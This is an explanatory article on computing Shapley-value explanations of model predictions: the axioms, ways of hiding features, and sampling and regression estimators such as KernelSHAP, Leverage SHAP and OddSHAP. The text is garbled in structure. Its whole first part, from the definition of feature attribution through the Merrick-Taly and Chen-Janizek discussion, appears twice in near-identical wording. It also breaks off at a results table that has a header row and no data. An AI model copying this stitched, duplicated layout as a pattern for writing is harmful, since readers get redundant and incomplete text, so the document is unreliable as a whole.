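# Fast explanations of neural network predictions: learned explainers, per-input computation, and what speed costs in faithfulness

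## What a Shapley explanation is and why it is expensive

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input (a column of a table, a word, a patch of an image) a score for how much it contributed to the output. In a linear model, each feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by its value. Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees carry out far too many operations for contributions to be read off this way. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) notes that part of the demand for explaining these models comes from law, citing the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the notices that American lenders owe applicants under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

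Suppose a lender's network scores loan applications and gives one applicant 10 points more than the average applicant. The input has three features: income (feature 1), repayment history (feature 2) and postcode (feature 3). Given only the income, the network would score the applicant 4 points above average. Given only the repayment history, it would score them 2 points above, and given both, 10 points above. The remaining 4 points appear only when a good income and a good repayment history occur together, so an attribution needs a rule for dividing them.

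### Dividing a prediction among its features

The Shapley value is the best-known rule of this kind. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for a problem in game theory: how to divide what a group earns when the earnings depend on who takes part. Chen and colleagues use the picture of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. In an explanation, features take the place of employees. A coalition is a subset S of the features that the model receives while the others stay hidden, and the value function v(S) gives the model's output for that coalition. For the loan applicant, measured in points above average, it looks like this:

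| Features shown | v |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| income (1) | 4 |
| repayment history (2) | 2 |
| postcode (3) | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 |
| all three | 10 |

Suppose we add the features one at a time, in random order, and credit each with the change in v when it is added. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Three features have six orders. Income adds 4 in the three orders where it comes before repayment history and 8 in the three where it comes after, so its Shapley value is 6. Repayment history adds 2 when it comes before income and 6 when it comes after, so its value is 4. The postcode never changes v, so its value is 0.

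The credit depends only on which features came earlier, not on their order among themselves. Grouping the orders by coalition gives the usual formula for d features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the marginal contribution of i to S. For income, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair, so φ₁ = 4/3 + 8/6 + 4/6 + 8/3 = 6, as before.

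Why this average and not another? Shapley proved that only one rule has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to v(all features) minus v(no features). Here 6 + 4 + 0 = 10.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero, like the postcode.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

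*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field's assumptions, gives the core of the proof. Any value function is a weighted sum of simple games, each of which has value 1 if all members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. The loan game, for example, is 4 times the game for income, plus 2 times the game for repayment history, plus 4 times the game for the pair. In the pair's game, the dummy property gives the postcode 0, and symmetry and efficiency then require an even split between income and repayment history. By linearity, income gets 4 + 2 = 6 in total and repayment history gets 2 + 2 = 4.

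*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made Shapley values the standard tool for explaining predictions, under the name SHAP. It showed that, among all methods that explain an output as a constant plus one term per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three properties close to the ones Shapley used.

### From eight coalitions to 10⁵⁹

An exact calculation needs v for every coalition, and d features have 2ᵈ coalitions. Three features make 8. A census dataset that researchers often use for tests has 13 feature columns, which make 8,192. Twenty features make just over a million, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at roughly that number of features.

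Computing exact Shapley values by enumerating coalitions is infeasible for images. A vision transformer, a type of network that cuts a picture into square patches, typically works with 14 × 14 = 196 patches, which form about 10⁵⁹ coalitions. A machine that ran the network a billion times per second would need some 3 × 10⁴² years to explain one picture. A general shortcut is unlikely, because computing Shapley values is an NP-hard problem, and no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in every case. Some models have structure that makes exact values efficient to compute, but neural networks in general do not. For a linear model with a suitable value function, the Shapley value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. For tree ensembles, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values in polynomial time.

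Practical methods therefore estimate the values from a limited number of coalitions. Their computation is usually measured in model evaluations, each of which is one run of the explained model on one coalition. The budget is the number of evaluations allowed for one explanation. Even estimates can be slow. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) reports that KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, took between 30 minutes and 2 hours per image for its estimates to settle, or roughly 300,000 to 1.2 million evaluations. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to speed up explanations, reports about 27 seconds for a much smaller image of 32 × 32 pixels. Newer hardware reduces the time but not the number of evaluations, and larger models need more computation for each evaluation.

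### Three ways to hide a feature

The loan table listed the model's output with the income hidden, but a network normally needs a value for every input, so somebody has to decide what to use in place of a hidden one. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 explanation methods in *Explaining by Removing* and found many ways to handle hidden inputs, including replacing them with zeros, blurred pixels or random values, and using a separate model for each subset of features. Three approaches are common for Shapley values.

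The simplest method is to take the value of every hidden feature from one fixed reference input, called a baseline. Computing each v(S) then takes a single run of the model, but the attributions depend on which baseline is chosen. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with a column for gender and a baseline of all zeros. Being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, even though the model and the person are the same. In images, pixels that match the baseline get no attribution, so a black baseline gives none to black objects.

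Random replacement avoids relying on a single reference by filling the hidden features from rows drawn from the data and averaging the outputs. Researchers call the results marginal or interventional Shapley values. With 100 background rows, each v(S) takes 100 model runs instead of one. The method also ignores how the visible and hidden features are related, so it can produce inputs describing people who could not exist, such as by combining one person's weight with another's body mass index.

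The third choice is the conditional expectation, the average output over inputs that match this one on the visible features. It uses realistic inputs but is hard to compute. In an example from Chen and colleagues, conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet leaves few people in any dataset, perhaps only the person in question. Researchers therefore approximate the conditional expectation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks pre-trained for tables. Work on fast explanations more often uses a surrogate, a copy of the model trained to predict the original's output from partly hidden inputs.

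In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) train the surrogate by drawing an input and a random coalition, replacing the hidden features with a mask value that never occurs in the data, and adjusting the surrogate to bring its output closer to the original model's output for the complete input. Many complete inputs look identical once masked, so the surrogate can return only one output for all of them. The output with the lowest expected loss is the average of the original model's outputs for those inputs, which is the conditional expectation. After training, computing each v(S) takes one run of the surrogate. For vision transformers, masking is more direct because the network can ignore the hidden patches when it combines information across the image.

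A surrogate only approximates the true conditional expectation, and its accuracy can rarely be checked because the true value is unknown outside synthetic data. Shapley values computed exactly from a surrogate are therefore exact only for that surrogate.

Each way of hiding features defines a different target, so two methods can disagree without either making an error. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show this with a removal company that screens applicants on two yes-or-no features, being male and being a good lifter. In its data, 10% of applicants are neither, 40% are men who lift badly and 50% are men who lift well. One model recommends every man. Another recommends only men who lift well. The applicant is a man who lifts well, so both models output 1. The table adds a fixed baseline, an applicant with neither feature, to their figures for the other two value functions:

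| How hidden features are filled | "Every man": male | "Every man": lifting | "Men who lift well": male | "Men who lift well": lifting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed baseline | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random replacement | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Conditional expectation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

All of these values are exact. Lifting gets 0.05 under the model that ignores it because every good lifter in the data is a man. Learning that someone lifts well therefore raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1, and the conditional version credits lifting with half of that rise. The dummy property and the other three properties still hold, but for v rather than for the model. For this reason, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, regard the appeal to uniqueness as meaningless until v is chosen. They tested a linear model of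 diabetes progression that used three of ten features, and the conditional version gave the other seven non-zero scores too.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether that is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. They trained a model of loan default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. Predicted risk fell much faster when the rankings came from random replacement than when they came from conditional values. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model to it. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. I would put more weight on the gene result.

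## What a Shapley explanation is and why it is expensive

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input (a column of a table, a word, a patch of an image) a score for how much it contributed to the output. In a linear model, each feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its coefficient. Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees carry out far too many operations for contributions to be read off this way. Part of the demand for explaining these models comes from law. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the notices that American lenders owe applicants under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

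Suppose a lender's network scores loan applications and gives one applicant 10 points more than the average applicant. The input has three features: income (feature 1), repayment history (feature 2) and postcode (feature 3). Given only the income, the model would put the applicant 4 points above average; given only the repayment history, 2 points; and given both, 10 points. The other 4 points appear only when a good income and a good history occur together, and an attribution needs a rule for dividing them.

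### Dividing a prediction among its features

The Shapley value is the best-known rule of this kind. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for a problem in game theory: how to divide what a group earns when the earnings depend on who takes part. Chen and colleagues use the picture of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. In an explanation, features take the place of employees. A coalition is a subset S of the features that the model receives while the others stay hidden, and the value function v(S) gives the model's output for that coalition. For the loan applicant, in points above average, it looks like this:

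| Features shown | v |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| income (1) | 4 |
| repayment history (2) | 2 |
| postcode (3) | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 |
| all three | 10 |

Suppose we add the features one at a time, in random order, and credit each with the change in v when it is added. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Three features have six orders. Income comes before repayment history in three of them, where it adds 4, and after it in the other three, where it adds 8, so its Shapley value is 6. Repayment history adds 2 when it comes before income and 6 when it comes after, so its value is 4. The postcode never changes v, so its value is 0.

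The credit depends only on which features came earlier, not on their order among themselves. Grouping the orders by coalition gives the usual formula for d features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the marginal contribution of i to S. For income, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair, so φ₁ = 4/3 + 8/6 + 4/6 + 8/3 = 6, as before.

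Shapley's reason for preferring this average was a proof that only one rule has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to v(all features) minus v(no features). Here 6 + 4 + 0 = 10.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero, like the postcode.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

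Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the core of the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field's assumptions. Any value function can be written as a weighted sum of simple games, each of which has value 1 if all members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. The loan game, for example, is 4 times the game for income, plus 2 times the game for repayment history, plus 4 times the game for the pair. In the pair's game, the dummy property gives the postcode 0, and symmetry and efficiency give income and repayment history 1/2 each. By linearity, the weighted shares add up, so income gets 4 + 2 = 6 and repayment history gets 2 + 2 = 4.

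Lundberg and Lee (2017) named this way of explaining predictions SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and most people now know it by that name. They showed that, among all methods that explain an output as a constant plus one term per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three properties close to Shapley's own.

### From eight coalitions to 10⁵⁹

An exact calculation needs v for every coalition, and d features have 2ᵈ coalitions. Three features give 8 coalitions, and the 13 columns of a census dataset that researchers often use for tests give 8,192. Twenty features, roughly the practical limit according to Sarpong and Commey, give just over a million.

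Exact computation is infeasible for images. A vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches, typically works with 14 × 14 = 196 patches, giving about 10⁵⁹ coalitions. A machine that ran the network a billion times per second would need some 3 × 10⁴² years to explain one picture. A general shortcut is unlikely because computing Shapley values is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that runs in polynomial time in every case. For a linear model with a suitable value function, the Shapley value is just the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, or coefficient × (value − mean). For tree ensembles, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values in polynomial time. Neural networks in general lack this kind of structure.

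The remaining option is to estimate the values from a limited number of coalitions. The computation is usually measured in model evaluations, each of which is one run of the explained model on one coalition. The budget is the number of evaluations that one explanation may use. Even estimates can be slow. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, ran a standard sampling method, KernelSHAP, on single images until its estimates converged. This took between 30 minutes and 2 hours per image, or roughly 300,000 to 1.2 million evaluations. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient XAI Techniques*, a survey of ways to speed up explanations, report about 27 seconds for a much smaller image of 32 × 32 pixels. Newer hardware shortens these times but doesn't reduce the number of evaluations, and larger models need more computation for each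 one.

### Three ways to hide a feature

The loan table listed the model's output with the income hidden, but a network normally needs a value for every input, so someone has to choose how to handle the hidden one. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines 26 explanation methods, which do this in many ways, including using zeros, blurred pixels, random values, or a separate model for each subset of features. Three ways are common for Shapley values.

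The simplest way to fill in hidden features is a fixed baseline, which takes all their values from one chosen reference input. Computing each v(S) then takes a single run of the model, but the reference is hard to choose. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with a column for gender and a baseline of all zeros. Being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, even though the model and the person are equivalent in both cases. On images, pixels that match the baseline get no credit, so a black baseline gives none to black objects.

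Random replacement fills the hidden features with values from rows drawn from the data, rather than from a single reference, and averages the model's outputs. Researchers call the results marginal or interventional Shapley values. With 100 background rows, computing each v(S) takes 100 model runs instead of one. Because the rows are drawn without regard to the visible features, the method can also create inputs that describe no possible person, for instance by combining one person's weight with another's body mass index.

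The remaining choice is the conditional expectation, which is the average output over inputs that agree with this one on the visible features. It uses realistic inputs but is hard to compute. Conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet, an example from Chen and colleagues, leaves few people in any dataset, perhaps only the person in question. Researchers therefore approximate it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks pre-trained for tables. Work on fast explanations more often uses a surrogate, a second model trained to predict the original's output from partly hidden inputs.

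*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes how to train the surrogate. Each training step draws an input and a random coalition, replaces the hidden features with a mask value that never occurs in the data, and adjusts the surrogate so that its output moves towards the original model's output for the complete input. Many complete inputs look identical once masked, so the surrogate can return only one output for all of them. The output with the lowest expected loss is the average of the original model's outputs for those inputs, which is the conditional expectation. After training, computing each v(S) takes one run of the surrogate. Masking is more direct for vision transformers, since the network can leave out the hidden patches when it combines information across the picture.

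A surrogate only approximates the true conditional expectation, which is unknown outside synthetic data, so its accuracy can rarely be checked. Even when Shapley values are computed exactly from the surrogate, they can differ from those based on the true conditional expectation.

Each way of hiding features defines a different target, so two methods can disagree without either making an error. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show this with a removal company that screens applicants on two yes-or-no features, being male and being a good lifter. In its data, 10% of applicants are neither, 40% are men who lift badly and 50% are men who lift well. One model recommends every man. Another recommends only men who lift well. The applicant is a man who lifts well, so both models output 1. The table adds a fixed baseline, an applicant with neither feature, to their figures for the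 other two value functions:

| Way of hiding features | "Every man": male | "Every man": lifting | "Men who lift well": male | "Men who lift well": lifting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed baseline | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random replacement | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Conditional expectation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

All of these values are exact. The odd entry is the 0.05 for lifting under the model that ignores lifting. It arises because every good lifter in the data is a man. Learning that someone lifts well therefore raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1, and the conditional version credits lifting with half of that rise. The dummy property still holds for v but not for the model, and the same is true of the other properties. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) concludes that the uniqueness proof means little as long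 as researchers can choose v. Its test case was a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten features, and the conditional version also gave non-zero scores to the seven unused features.

Some researchers don't regard that as a defect. Covert and colleagues argue that the conditional version is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the axioms of probability. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on what the explanation is for. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model of loan default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from random replacement than when it came from the conditional version. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000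 genes and fitted a sparse linear model to it. The conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. The loan result is less surprising, because for a linear model the score under random replacement is exactly the change that resetting the feature produces.

### The same values as a regression

The Shapley value has a second definition, and most of the fast methods rest on it. Suppose one wants to approximate v by an additive rule, in which each feature contributes a fixed amount φᵢ whichever others are present. When features interact, no such rule fits every coalition, so one looks for the amounts with the smallest weighted squared error:

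minimise Σ π(S) · [ v(S) − v(none) − φ(S) ]², with all the φᵢ together equal to v(all) − v(none)

Here φ(S) is the sum of the amounts for the features in S, and the sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one. The side condition is efficiency again. The weight π(S) is the Shapley kernel:

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With these weights the solution is exactly the Shapley value, a result that Jethani and colleagues trace to work by Charnes and others in 1988. The formula would give the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so efficiency enters as a constraint instead. The kernel favours coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. For 196 patches, the coalitions of a single patch carry about 49 times as much weight in total as the coalitions of 98 patches, although there are vastly fewer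 of them.

In the loan game, all six coalitions in the sum happen to have the same weight, 1/3. The attributions 6, 4 and 0 miss v by 2 points on four coalitions and fit the other two exactly, so their squared errors add up to 16. An even split of 5, 5 and 0 has a total squared error of 20. Without the side condition, the best fit is 5.2, 3.2 and −0.8, which adds up to 7.6 instead of 10 and gives the useless postcode a negative score.

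The correct Shapley values give an error of 16, because no additive rule can reproduce the interaction between income and history. A low error therefore does not by itself show that the attributions are right. But the regression is very useful in practice, because it turns the search for Shapley values into an optimisation problem that one can work on with a sample of coalitions and without knowing any Shapley value in advance.

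### Computing each explanation or learning to produce it

There are two ways to use this regression. A per-instance method computes each input's explanation separately. KernelSHAP, for example, samples coalitions and solves the regression again for every input. An amortised explainer is a network trained once on many inputs that then outputs an explanation in one forward pass, a single run from input to output. FastSHAP trains such a network to minimise the regression error.

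On the 13-column census data, Chuang and colleagues report that, excluding training time, each explanation took about 0.99 seconds with a sampling method using 4,000 permutations and 0.00015 seconds with a learned explainer called CoRTX. CoRTX was about 6,600 times faster, but its error was about three times as large (0.007 compared with 0.0021).

Gradient-based attributions take less computation than Shapley explanations. They score each feature by how strongly the output responds to small changes in it. A backward pass through the network, from output to input, computes these responses. Integrated Gradients, the best-known version, adds them up along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

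### Two meanings of accuracy

"Accurate" can mean two things in this literature. It can mean close to reference Shapley values, which researchers compute exactly or by sampling until the estimates barely move. The distance from these values is the estimation error. It can also mean faithful, which is how well the explanation matches what the model does. Researchers usually test faithfulness by hiding or revealing features and watching the output.

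An estimate can be closer to the exact Shapley values and still rank the features incorrectly. In the loan game, an estimate of 9, 1 and 0 lies about 4.2 from the exact values, twice as far as an estimate of 4.5, 5.5 and 0, but only the first ranks the features correctly. Hiding its top feature, income, cuts the score from 10 to 2, whereas hiding the top feature of the closer estimate, repayment history, cuts it only to 4. A test based only on the ranking would therefore rate the estimate with the larger error higher. An estimate can also match its reference values perfectly but tell the user little about the model because of how the value function fills in the hidden features.

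Covert and colleagues evaluated their learned explainer for vision transformers in two ways, neither of which can replace the other. The explainer's output reached a correlation of nearly 0.8 with reference values for the target class. In separate tests that hid or revealed patches, it mostly beat explanations based on gradients or on the network's attention weights.

### Three positions and four disputes

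Some researchers keep the per-instance approach and try to spend the model evaluations more cleverly, by choosing better coalitions or by using what they know about the network's structure. Others accept a long training run in exchange for explanations that take milliseconds. A third position is to build the explanation into the predictor from the start, or to pre-train one explainer that serves many datasets. The three camps disagree on four points:

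- Total cost. Training an explainer also uses model evaluations, so the comparison depends on how many inputs need explaining.
- What counts as faithful. A method can come closer to the Shapley values of one value function and still do worse in a test that hides features differently.
- Whether a learned explainer can give away the answer. An explainer that selects features may pass on the predicted class through the pattern of its selection instead of through the content of the features, a fault known as encoding.
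- How badly an explanation can fail on a single input. A small average error over thousands of loan applications is little comfort to the one applicant whose explanation is wrong.

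## Computing each explanation separately by sampling coalitions

A per-instance method works with any model that returns an output for a given input. It needs no training run, and no data beyond what the value function uses to fill in hidden features. With enough evaluations, its estimates converge to the exact Shapley values of the input, however unusual that input is. New estimators introduced between 2024 and 2026 reduced the computation required, which is the usual objection to these methods. For the same number of model evaluations, they cut the error by a factor of two in some tests and more than ten in others.

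### Random orders and their reverses

Permutation sampling, which Castro, Gómez and Tejada described in 2009, averages each feature's credit over a random sample of orders, whereas the exact Shapley value averages over all of them. Each order takes d − 1 new evaluations, since v(none) and v(all) are the same for every order.

In the loan game, a single order gives income either 4 or 8 points instead of the correct 6, so its error is always 2. Averaging k random orders reduces the typical error to 2/√k. Reaching an error of 0.1 would take 400 orders, even though the game has only eight coalitions. The same square-root rule holds for an image with 10⁵⁹ coalitions. Halving the error takes four times as many evaluations, which is the main reason sampling is slow. Two runs with different random seeds also give different attributions for the same input, a known problem with text.

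Averaging each order with its reverse removes much of this error. In the order 1, 2, 3, the loan applicant's attributions are (4, 6, 0). In the order 3, 2, 1, they are (8, 2, 0). The mean, (6, 4, 0), is exact.

This works because income and repayment history together add 4 extra points, and any order credits all 4 to whichever comes later. The reverse order credits them to the other feature, so the mean splits them evenly, as the Shapley value does. The same is true of every interaction between two features, so one order and its reverse would be enough for a model with no interactions among three or more features. For an image of 196 patches, that would take 392 evaluations.

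Averaging an order with its reverse leaves an error when three or more features interact. Suppose the lender's network added another 6 points only when it received all three features. The Shapley value would give each feature 2 of those points. The order 1, 2, 3 gives all 6 to the postcode, and its reverse gives all 6 to income. The mean therefore gives 3 points each to income and the postcode, and none to repayment history.

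The two orders also produce complementary coalitions. Going forwards, the method evaluates {1} and {1, 2}; going backwards, it evaluates their complements, {2, 3} and {3}. Paired sampling, also known as antithetic sampling, applies the same idea to estimators that don't use orders. Whenever such an estimator draws a coalition, it also evaluates its complement. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) found that pairing reduced the squared error of their own estimator by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size they tried.

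### Regression on sampled coalitions

Permutation sampling uses each evaluation for at most two features: the one that completes the coalition and the one that comes next. KernelSHAP uses each evaluation for all features at once, by way of the regression that defines the Shapley values:

1. Evaluate v(none) and v(all), which fix the sum of the attributions.
2. Draw coalitions at random, with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel, and evaluate v on each.
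3. Find the attributions that have the right sum and the smallest squared error on the drawn coalitions.

The kernel now determines how often each coalition is drawn, so step 3 can weight them all equally. The version in the widely used SHAP library also draws coalitions in pairs and avoids drawing the same one twice when the budget allows. If the budget covers every coalition, the result is exact.

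Drawing in proportion to the kernel is a rule of thumb, and Musco and Witter replaced it with a rule from the theory of regression. The leverage of a data point measures how strongly a fit depends on it, and sampling by leverage gives a nearly optimal fit from few points. Computing leverage for 2ᵈ coalitions one by one would be hopeless, but here it has a simple formula. Since efficiency already fixes the sum of the attributions, the coalitions only have to settle the differences between features. A coalition that shows half the patches of an image bears on more of those differences than one that shows a single patch, and the factor |S|(d − |S|) measures how much more. Multiplying the kernel by this factor cancels most of it and leaves

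leverage of S = 1 / C(d, |S|)

All coalitions of the same size have the same leverage, and the leverages for each size add up to the same total. Leverage SHAP draws a size uniformly from 1 to d − 1, then draws a coalition uniformly from those of that size. It weights each coalition in the regression to correct for its probability of being drawn.

With 196 patches, about 17% of KernelSHAP's draws show only one patch or hide only one, compared with 1% for Leverage SHAP. Coalitions that show between a quarter and three quarters of the patches make up 19% of the draws under KernelSHAP and 51% under Leverage SHAP. Neither method takes into account what the features are, so using that information could save computation in another way. *RelShap* (2026) treats some coalitions of relational data as equivalent and replaces each drawn coalition with a standard representative, without changing the underlying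 estimator's sampling probabilities or weights.

The theorem behind Leverage SHAP bounds the regression error. Take a budget of the order of

d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

evaluations. With probability 1 − δ, the error of the estimate over all coalitions is then at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible error, which is the error of the true Shapley values. The budget grows almost in proportion to the number of features, although the number of coalitions grows exponentially. In the loan game the lowest error is 16, so ε = 0.25 would allow an error of 20, the same as for an even split of 5, 5 and 0.

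A corollary is that the squared distance between the estimate and the Shapley values is at most εγ times the squared length of the Shapley values. Here γ is the ratio of what the best additive rule misses in v to what it captures. It is 0 for an additive model and 3/7 for the loan game, where it comes entirely from the interaction between income and repayment history.

This guarantee is useful for comparing methods but gives no error bar for a particular explanation, because the formula for the budget leaves a constant unspecified and computing γ exactly requires evaluating every coalition. Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99% also multiplies the second term of the budget by ten.

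Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight datasets with a budget of ten evaluations per feature. On the larger datasets they explained tree ensembles, because TreeSHAP can compute exact values for those models. On Communities and Crime, which has 101 features, the mean squared error relative to the squared length of the true attributions was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the library's version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. After taking square roots, these errors are about 34%, 15% and 12% of the length of the true attributions. Across the datasets, Leverage SHAP roughly halved the error of the library's version, but on Communities and Crime most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP came from pairing and sampling without repeats, which the library's version already uses.

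### Fitting a better model of v

KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP both fit an additive rule, so they do worse the more the features interact. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, allow any approximation f whose own Shapley values are easy to compute, such as an ensemble of decision trees. Their method, RegressionMSR, has three steps:

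1. Draw coalitions, evaluate v on them, and fit f to the results.
2. Compute the exact Shapley values of f.
3. Estimate the Shapley values of the remainder, v − f, by sampling, and add them.

Linearity guarantees that the two parts add up to the Shapley values of v. Suppose f gives the loan applicant 4 points for income and 2 for repayment history but misses the interaction. Its Shapley values are (4, 2, 0). The remainder is 4 for the two coalitions that contain both features and 0 for the rest, so its Shapley values are (2, 2, 0). The two sets of values add up to (6, 4, 0).

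Step 3 uses maximum sample reuse, the MSR in the name. Each evaluated coalition counts towards every feature, with a plus sign for the features inside it and a minus sign for those outside. The technique's noise grows with the size of the values it averages, so it performs poorly on its own but much better on the remainder, whose values are small wherever f fits well.

A tree ensemble overfits the coalitions it is trained on, so the remainder looks smaller on those coalitions than on others. Witter and colleagues therefore split the coalitions into ten parts, fit f on nine, estimate the remainder on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. This makes the estimate unbiased. Skipping this procedure makes the tree version 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but its error is typically 1.8 times as large.

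With 40 evaluations per feature on eight datasets, the tree version had a mean relative squared error of 0.000135, compared with 0.000457 for Leverage SHAP, 0.000876 for KernelSHAP and 0.00148 for permutation sampling. The differences varied widely between datasets. On the census data, where the explained model was a neural network, the tree version's error was 31 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP. On a synthetic dataset with independent features the two were nearly equal, and on real-estate prices Leverage SHAP was slightly better. With few evaluations per feature, the trees have too little data to fit well, and KernelSHAP is more accurate. Researchers have also used RegressionMSR as the per-instance method to compare with a learned explainer.

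*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) instead captures interactions by adding them to the regression. It gives each chosen group of features its own coefficient, which counts only when the whole group is present, and then divides that coefficient equally among the group's members. For the loan game, the fitted coefficients are 4 for income, 2 for repayment history, 0 for the postcode and 4 for the pair of income and history. Adding half of the pair's coefficient to each member's own coefficient again gives (6, 4, 0).

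The large number of groups makes the regression slow to solve. With 101 features there are 5,050 pairs and 166,650 triples, and the solving time grows at least with the square of the number of coefficients. But Fumagalli, Witter and Musco proved that KernelSHAP with paired sampling, which fits no pair coefficients, gives exactly the same attributions as PolySHAP with all the pairs included. Researchers had known for years that paired sampling helped, and this was the first explanation that held for every value function.

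### The odd part of the value function

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, found the general principle. Any value function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when one swaps a coalition for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same:

v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2
v_even(S) = [v(S) + v(complement of S)] / 2

Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. For a feature i and a coalition S without it, let T contain the remaining features. Then S is the complement of T ∪ {i}, and S ∪ {i} is the complement of T. The even part has the same value on a coalition and its complement, so adding i to S changes it by the same amount as adding i to T, but with the opposite sign. The Shapley formula gives the two changes equal weight, so they cancel.

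The loan game shows what this achieves:

| Coalition | v | Complement's v | Odd part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| income | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| repayment history | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| postcode | 0 | 10 | −5 |

The other four coalitions are the complements of these, and their entries in the last column have the opposite signs. Every entry in that column equals −5, plus 6 if income is present, plus 4 if repayment history is present. The interaction cancels, leaving an additive rule whose coefficients are the Shapley values. This happens for any value function without interactions among three or more features. Pairing isolates the odd part automatically, because it supplies v for both a coalition and its complement.

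OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues built on this result, fits only the odd part. It describes v with terms that equal +1 or −1 depending on whether the coalition contains an even or odd number of features from some group. Such a term is odd exactly when the group has an odd number of members, so OddSHAP leaves out even-sized groups. It first fits a tree ensemble to paired coalitions and uses the ensemble only to find the most important odd-sized groups of three or more features. It then runs the regression on the single features and these groups, and computes the Shapley values from the coefficients. By default it allows one coefficient for every ten evaluations. With 101 features and a budget of 11,126 evaluations, it can include 1,012 groups, chosen from 166,650 possible triples and many larger groups.

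The table gives mean squared errors from the OddSHAP tests, mostly at budgets close to 100 evaluations per feature. The first two models are neural networks and the others are tree ensembles. Each row has its own scale, so errors are comparable only within a row.

| Explained model | Features | Budget | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | PolySHAP with triples | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
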